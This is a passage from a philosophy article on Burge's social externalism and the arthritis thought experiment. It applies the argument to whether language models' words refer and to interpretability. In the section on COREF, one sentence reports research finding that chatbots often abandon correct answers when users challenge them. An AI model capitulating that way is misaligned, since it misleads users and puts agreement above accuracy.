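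It also weakens the original motive, since exact duplicates no longer have to share all their contents. Burge's case may avoid this problem because the counterpart is the same man in different circumstances, who could perhaps have had the very same experiences.

### Knowing what one thinks

Narrow content also appeals to people who think that we know our own minds in a special way. The patient does not need to consult a dictionary to find out what he is afraid of. But if his neighbours' usage helps determine what he thinks, it can seem that he ought to check that usage first.

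McKinsey (1991), in *Anti-Individualism and Privileged Access*, turns this unease into an argument. His example is water, but the argument runs the same way for arthritis:

1. The patient can know by reflection alone that he is thinking that arthritis is painful.
2. If social externalism is true, he can also know by reflection alone that he could not think this unless certain surroundings existed, such as a community that uses "arthritis" in a certain way.
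3. He could therefore deduce, without looking, that such a community exists.
4. But nobody can know by reflection alone that other people exist and speak in a certain way.

The first two claims lead to a conclusion that the fourth rules out, so McKinsey thinks we must give up either externalism or this kind of self-knowledge. His objection is that the patient could work out too much about his community from what he already knows. He does not assume that the patient must know about his community before he can know his own thoughts.

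Donald Davidson tried to reconcile externalism with self-knowledge by arguing that a thought can be in the head even if we identify it by something outside, just as a sunburn is a condition of the skin though we identify it by its cause, the sun. McKinsey replies that this protects only the patient's knowledge that some episode is occurring in him, not his knowledge of what kind of episode it is. On this reading, Davidson in effect rejects the claim that the patient knows by reflection that he is thinking about arthritis.

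Burge wanted to keep the first claim. In "Individualism and Self-Knowledge" (1988), he discussed judgements such as "I am thinking, with this very thought, that arthritis is painful". To make this judgement, the patient has to think that arthritis is painful, so the judgement makes itself true. Whatever fixes the content of the thought also fixes the content of the judgement about it. The counterpart's thought and his judgement about it both concern tharthritis, so he cannot get it wrong either. Neither man has to investigate his community to know what he is thinking. However, only judgements about what one is thinking at that moment make themselves true in this way. The patient can think that he has arthritis in his thigh without believing or fearing it, so he needs some other way of knowing that he fears it.

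Self-verifying judgements support the first claim, but Burge has to reject the second to block the deduction. As McKinsey reads him, he treats the dependence of thoughts on surroundings like a person's dependence on his mother. Perhaps the patient could not have existed without her, but he cannot deduce that she existed by reflecting on his own existence. McKinsey objects that this kind of dependence is too common to be what externalists mean. If it were enough, all of the patient's mental states would be wide because he had a mother. He concludes that externalists must mean that one can deduce the existence of external things from the thought.

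An externalist can also reject the second claim without treating the patient's dependence on his neighbours' usage as merely like having a mother. According to the arthritis argument, two internal duplicates can differ in content. This is not trivially true of every mental state, since a duplicate with a different mother could still believe that two and two make four. Nor does it let the patient deduce that he has neighbours. He depends on their usage because he understands "arthritis" incompletely, but for all he can tell by reflection, he understands the word perfectly or even invented it.

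A different problem arises if someone moves the patient to the counterpart's community without his noticing. At first he goes on thinking about arthritis. After years of talking to people who use "arthritis" more widely, he presumably comes to think about tharthritis, and nothing feels different to him. Paul Boghossian used such cases in 1989 to argue that externalists cannot explain self-knowledge. To know that he is thinking about arthritis, the patient seems to need to be able to rule out that he is thinking about tharthritis, which he can't do by reflection.

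Burge rejects that requirement. He holds that a person can know what he is thinking without being able to tell whether it is the same as what he thought before, or would have thought elsewhere. Each of the moved patient's self-verifying judgements is still true when he makes it. Critics answer that once people actually move between such communities, the possibility that they are thinking the other community's thought is too relevant to ignore. Burge's reply also creates a problem for reasoning. The moved patient might remember that his father had "arthritis", notice that he too has "arthritis", and conclude that they had the same disease. If the memory keeps its old content, he has confused two ailments and could not discover the mistake by thinking carefully.

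A theory that gives each belief two contents can explain why the patient notices no change. On the two-dimensional account, he defers throughout to whatever community surrounds him, so the epistemic content of his belief can stay the same while its subjunctive content shifts. McKinsey himself had suggested that we have privileged access to a narrow content alongside the wide one. But such access gives the patient less self-knowledge than he seemed to have, because he took himself to know that he was thinking about arthritis.

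### What counts as internal?

The dispute assumes that we can separate what is internal to a thinker from what is not. Gertler (2012) argues in *Understanding the Internalism-Externalism Debate* that no definition of "internal" draws this line in a way that fits how philosophers use the labels "internalist" and "externalist". If internal properties are physical properties inside the skin, then Descartes, whom philosophers treat as the model internalist, was an externalist, because he denied that physical properties fix what we think.

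Without the word "physical", the definition is purely spatial, and Katalin Farkas has a counterexample to it. Two people in 1750 have diseases that look the same and that both call "meningitis", but different bacteria cause them. The case is like Putnam's water case, except that the difference is inside the patients' heads. If "internal" means "inside the skin", an internalist could accept that the two people have different thoughts, and an argument just like Putnam's would no longer count against internalism.

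Farkas proposed that internal facts are those that affect how things appear to the thinker. Gertler objects that externalism would then conflict with privileged access by definition, and that Burge's attempt to reconcile them would be a simple confusion. A more neutral definition counts a property as internal if having it does not require anything distinct from the thinker to exist. This definition classifies the familiar views correctly, but it only restates the question of where the thinker ends.

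Gertler recommends dropping the debate in its current form and asking more precise questions, such as whether a difference in the concepts experts possess can be enough for a difference in what someone else thinks. Burge's argument would need little revision to fit these questions, because its premises can specify what the patient and the counterpart share, including their bodily histories and inner speech, without using the word "internal".

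## Reference and meaning in language models

Philosophers disagree about where a person ends and the surroundings begin, but the boundary of a language model is easier to draw. The model is a neural network that learns to predict text, and what it learns is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Two copies with the same weights run the same computation on the same input, so it is clear what counts as an internal duplicate. It is much less clear whether the copies' words or internal states are about anything.

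We can ask whether the words in a model's output refer to anything, whether the model refers to anything by producing them, and whether it has beliefs or other states with content. These questions could have different answers. For example, a tourist who reads a Finnish sentence aloud from a phrasebook may produce words that refer to trains even if she doesn't refer to anything herself. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) discuss whether the words refer and set aside whether the model does.

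Burge's argument concerns what determines the content of beliefs, and it assumes that the patient has beliefs. Internalists accept this and dispute only what he believes about his thigh. A language model may have no beliefs at all, and the arthritis case does not show otherwise. But if a man can think about arthritis while being wrong about its definition, a model's mistakes about arthritis do not by themselves show that none of its states are about arthritis.

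In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) tries to avoid the debate about machine minds by widening the categories of belief and desire. In his wider sense, even a thermostat plausibly represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and has a goal of 70 degrees. Burge's question about what fixes content can then apply to a model's representations even if they are not beliefs.

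### Two early applications

In their 2006 paper *Societal Grounding is Essential to Meaningful Language Use*, DeVault, Oved and Stone asked what a computer system would have to do to mean what people mean by a word. They cited Burge's "arthritis" as one of the words that people use meaningfully despite ignorance or error, and did not want to hold machines to a standard that people fail. Their example was COREF, a program that works with a human user to pick out shapes on a screen.

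COREF's target was a solid red rectangle. The program classified a rectangle as square if the ratio of its length to its width was at most 1 plus a small tolerance, as the target's was, so it output "it's a square". When the user asked whether it meant a rectangle, COREF answered no. The user then told it that there was no square, but COREF ignored this and described "the square" as solid.

DeVault and colleagues argued that COREF failed to mean square because it did nothing about the correction, not because its definition was faulty, since people get by with faulty definitions too. They proposed that to mean square, a system must acquire its internal symbol either by perceiving squares or from someone who already means square by a word. It must also keep reconciling its use of the symbol with what it hears and perceives. In a hypothetical improved version, COREF asks whether the solid shape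 is a square, the user says no, and COREF adjusts its tolerance. These conditions fit the arthritis case, where the patient's readiness to accept correction also matters only in combination with his community's usage.

Current chatbots accept correction far more readily than COREF did, perhaps too readily. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, cite research that found chatbots often abandon a correct answer when a user challenges it. Such a chatbot might accept the doctor's correction about arthritis, and then accept the patient's if he insisted that arthritis can occur in the thigh. Agreeing with the current user is different from deferring to a community's usage. A correction also doesn't change the model's weights unless developers train it again, so the model may repeat the mistake in its next conversation.

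Patrick Butlin argued in 2021 that social externalism would allow chatbots to share our concepts, but that GPT-3, an early large language model, could not. On his account, a state represents the world only if it has the function of carrying information about the world, and an artefact's functions come from what its makers designed it to do. A medical chatbot has to diagnose the user, so it needs states that carry information about rashes and headaches. The makers of GPT-3 trained it only to continue text, so it needed information only about words. It could answer many trivia questions, but Butlin thought it might have stored only that sentences like "John succeeded Richard I" are common, without representing anything about kings.

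Butlin thinks that once a chatbot has states about the world, language can let it use concepts it only partly understands, as it does for Burge's patient. He imagines a chatbot that takes "tattoo" to mean any ink mark on the skin, so it applies the word to a mark from a marker pen, then changes its usage when the user corrects it. The chatbot has never seen skin, which Butlin treats as another kind of incomplete understanding. A medical chatbot could define arthritis correctly without ever having felt anything, unlike Burge's patient, who knows what sore joints feel like but gets the definition wrong.

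Many of today's chatbots are closer, by Butlin's test, to his medical chatbot than to GPT-3. After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further on people's ratings of its answers and on tasks such as writing programs that have to work. Stone and Stojnić quote a journalist who asked GPT-5 to find a camp for his children on two odd days and enrolled them in one that it listed. If developers design a model for such work, it has a function that concerns camps and not just the word "camp". The case is not clear-cut, because people sometimes give high ratings to flattering falsehoods. But Butlin's test depends on what the makers intended, and they intend the model to help with the user's task. Even if a model has this function, its training may not have produced states that carry the right information.

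### Does borrowing a meaning take an intention?

Mandelkern and Linzen require less of a model than Butlin did. Their example is Luke, who has never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano until he reads that "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". The proof was Kurt Gödel's. When Luke repeats the claim in a text message, he says something false about Peano, even though his only substantial belief about Peano is true of Gödel. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, they would not have said anything about anyone. On this view, Luke differs from the ants because he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. A model that learns from the same sentence has also received a word with that history, so if the model belongs to the community, its word "Peano" refers to Peano.

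Mandelkern and Linzen observe that chatbots converse in fairly ordinary ways, which makes them look more like Luke than like the ants, but they do not claim to have shown that models belong to the linguistic community. They also allow that a speaker may need an implicit intention to use words as the community does, such as we would credit to a small child, and they leave open whether a model could have one. They cite the philosopher Gary Ostertag, who denies that models have it.

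Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, deny it too. They rely on the philosopher Saul Kripke's remark that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark has not borrowed the name's reference. To borrow it, one has to intend to use the name for the same man. Burge's description of the patient mentions no such intention, so a follower of Burge need not accept this requirement. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue from ambiguity. The sentence "A bat is stuck in the window" could concern an animal or a piece of sports equipment, and they think that only the speaker's intention settles which. The intention can be implicit. It is enough that a thought containing the speaker's concept of the animal leads her to say "bat".

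Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a model has nothing of this kind. It first breaks text into short strings of characters and represents each string by a vector, a list of numbers. They say that "bat" gets the same vector whichever meaning it has, and that the network has no information about whether its vectors encode language or the brain activity of a fish. In their view, we find the output meaningful because we in effect pretend that a competent speaker produced it.

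Evidence about the internal states of models counts against part of this argument. Current language models may start with the same vector for every use of "bat", but they then recompute it using the surrounding words. Stone and Stojnić describe how training pushes the vectors for "racket" towards words like "tennis" in some sentences and "din" in others. They cite studies finding that models generally separate fine-grained senses of a word. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, points to other findings, including internal features that correspond to particular entities, and argues that such structures can affect what a model outputs. Rhee takes this as indirect evidence for a derivative kind of reference, not for the human kind.

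A model can therefore have one internal state for "bat" the animal and another for "bat" the sports equipment, and either can lead it to output the word. That is close to what Hattiangadi and Schoubye require of an implicit intention. They could reply that these states only track which words occur together, which is not the same as having a concept of an animal. The evidence does not refute this reply, because two states can differ without either being about bats. But their argument then depends on a claim about what the states represent, and externalists think that what a state represents depends on the model's history and surroundings as well as its internal structure.

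It is more doubtful whether models have communicative intentions in a fuller sense. Stone and Stojnić argue that training favours text that people rate highly, which doesn't guarantee that a model aims to get a particular message across, and that step-by-step reasoning and extra tools don't change this. They still defend the ordinary view that chatbot output is meaningful, because they deny that meaning requires such intentions even in people. Someone who means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae may say "rats" by mistake, and what he says is false rather than meaningless. On their account, a speaker's word has its meaning because the process of producing speech selected an entry in his mental vocabulary with the right history, which runs back through other speakers to whoever coined the word. Models acquire such entries from text and select among them, so their words have their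 usual meanings.

The argument from slips of the tongue is not conclusive. The man who says "rats" has other intentions, including to speak English, and these might give the mistaken word its meaning. Stone and Stojnić also compare chatbots to a chess program, whose outputs count as moves even though it does not intend to follow the rules. This comparison is more persuasive, although a critic could answer that the outputs count as moves because people set the program up to play chess.

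Matthew Stone also co-wrote the 2006 paper about COREF, which set stricter conditions for meaning. The two positions are compatible if COREF's sentence could mean that the target was a square without COREF itself meaning this. In that case, the sentence was false, which is how the user took it.

The linguists Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, object that names such as "Peano" are a special case. The history of that name leads back to a man, but the history of "democracy" or "love" doesn't lead back to any object. "Here" and "now" depend on the speaker's situation, and a language model does not seem to have a location that its "here" could pick out. They also deny that words refer at all, since in their view only people do. They suggest that a model's summary of research on electrons can be about electrons, as the same text written by a person would be,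 even though the model does not refer to electrons.

"Democracy" is a problem for a theory that traces every word back to an object or a sample. It is less of a problem for Burge, who thinks his argument also covers abstract nouns. Even for "arthritis", a sample doesn't settle what the word applies to, because the patient's community and the counterpart's could both have first used it for the same swollen knuckle. They differ in how doctors and others went on to apply the word. If usage can settle what "arthritis" applies to, it can presumably do the same for "democracy", so far as anything does. But usage doesn't determine where a chatbot is, so the objection about "here" still stands.

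### Two networks with the same weights

We can adapt Burge's three steps to language models. The adaptation is an extrapolation from the arthritis case, not an argument that Burge gave.

Suppose a network has learned the word "arthritis" from text written by people in the patient's community. A man describes the pain in his thigh, and the network outputs "You have arthritis in your thigh". If the word has its usual meaning, this sentence is false.

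Suppose a network with exactly the same weights learned the word from people in the counterpart's community, where "arthritis" also covers the ailment in the man's thigh. Given the same description, it outputs the same sentence.

None of the people who wrote this network's training text used "arthritis" to mean arthritis, so it is hard to see how the network's word could mean that. If the word applies to anything, it applies to tharthritis, and the sentence is true. The networks have the same weights and perform the same computation, but "arthritis" has a different extension in each.

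Hattiangadi and Schoubye would deny that either network's word means anything. Even if they are wrong, P2, the premise that such duplicates are possible, is harder to defend for networks than for Burge's patient. A man can easily go through life without learning exactly what "arthritis" covers. Large language models, however, learn from medical texts and dictionaries. One community's texts would restrict arthritis to the joints, while the other's would include reports of arthritic thighs, so training on them would normally produce different weights.

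For the weights to be identical, the training text would have to be identical in both communities and contain only casual uses of the word, such as complaints about stiff fingers. Training would also have to start from the same initial weights and go through the text in the same order. This is far-fetched but coherent, and it puts the network in the position of the patient, who also picked up the word casually. The network would have learned nothing directly from the doctors and dictionary writers whose usage restricts the word. But if Burge is right about people, the casual speakers' word already had the range their community gave it, and the network could inherit that range from them.

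Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe a similar case but use it to argue that language models' outputs are not meaningful. They imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with the same syntax as English but very different meanings. If its text had the same statistical patterns as ours, a model would plausibly learn the same weights from it. They conclude that a model's outputs are not sensitive to whether people can understand them, contrary to what some defenders of meaningful output had claimed. This argument may succeed against those defenders, but it should not trouble a social externalist. Until the doctor answers, the patient would have said and done the same things in either community, and Burge does not conclude that the patient's words are meaningless. If identical brains can go with different meanings, identical weights could too.

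If social externalism applies to language models, then the weights alone do not determine what a model's internal states are about. This matters for interpretability research, which tries to explain what AI systems do in terms people can understand. Chalmers wants researchers to work towards "thought logging", a running record of a system's most relevant beliefs, goals and similar states. He compares this to a problem set by the philosopher David Lewis: given all the facts about a man called Karl as a physical system, work out what Karl believes, desires and means. If Burge is right, facts about Karl alone are not enough. Similarly, a log based only on weights and internal activity would be the same for two networks identical in those respects, even if one network's state concerned arthritis and the other's concerned tharthritis.

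Chalmers thinks that an AI system's attitudes probably depend on its environment as well as its internal structure, and he suggests either giving the interpreter information about the environment or recording only narrow content. In practice this dependence may often go unnoticed, because the researcher and the model share a community. A researcher who finds a state that becomes active in discussions of swollen joints will label it "arthritis", a word whose meaning depends on how the community uses it. The label could mislead if the model had learned from people who used the word differently.

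### How models could change what words mean

Language models can in turn influence communities. Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026), in *Technohybridism*, point out that if content depends partly on a community's practices, a technology that takes part in those practices can alter it. They cite an estimate that authors used language models on at least 13.5 per cent of biomedical abstracts published in 2024. Another study found that words typical of model output have become more frequent in unscripted speech since the release of ChatGPT. As Liapis and Panagopoulos acknowledge, such findings do not yet show that any word has changed its meaning. A common usage is not automatically a norm, and one sign that it has become a norm is that people treat departures from it as errors.

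In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) suggest that artificial systems could help fix what words mean, as medical experts do for "arthritis" in Burge's example. They think this is a natural step if such systems can have states with content. People would have to treat the system as an authority on the word, as the patient treats his doctor, and a large volume of output alone would not be enough. Suppose patients took their questions to chatbots, the chatbots agreed that arthritis can occur in the thigh, and doctors and dictionary writers eventually adopted this usage. The patient's community would then use the word as his counterpart's community does, and a man who said he had arthritis in his thigh could be right.
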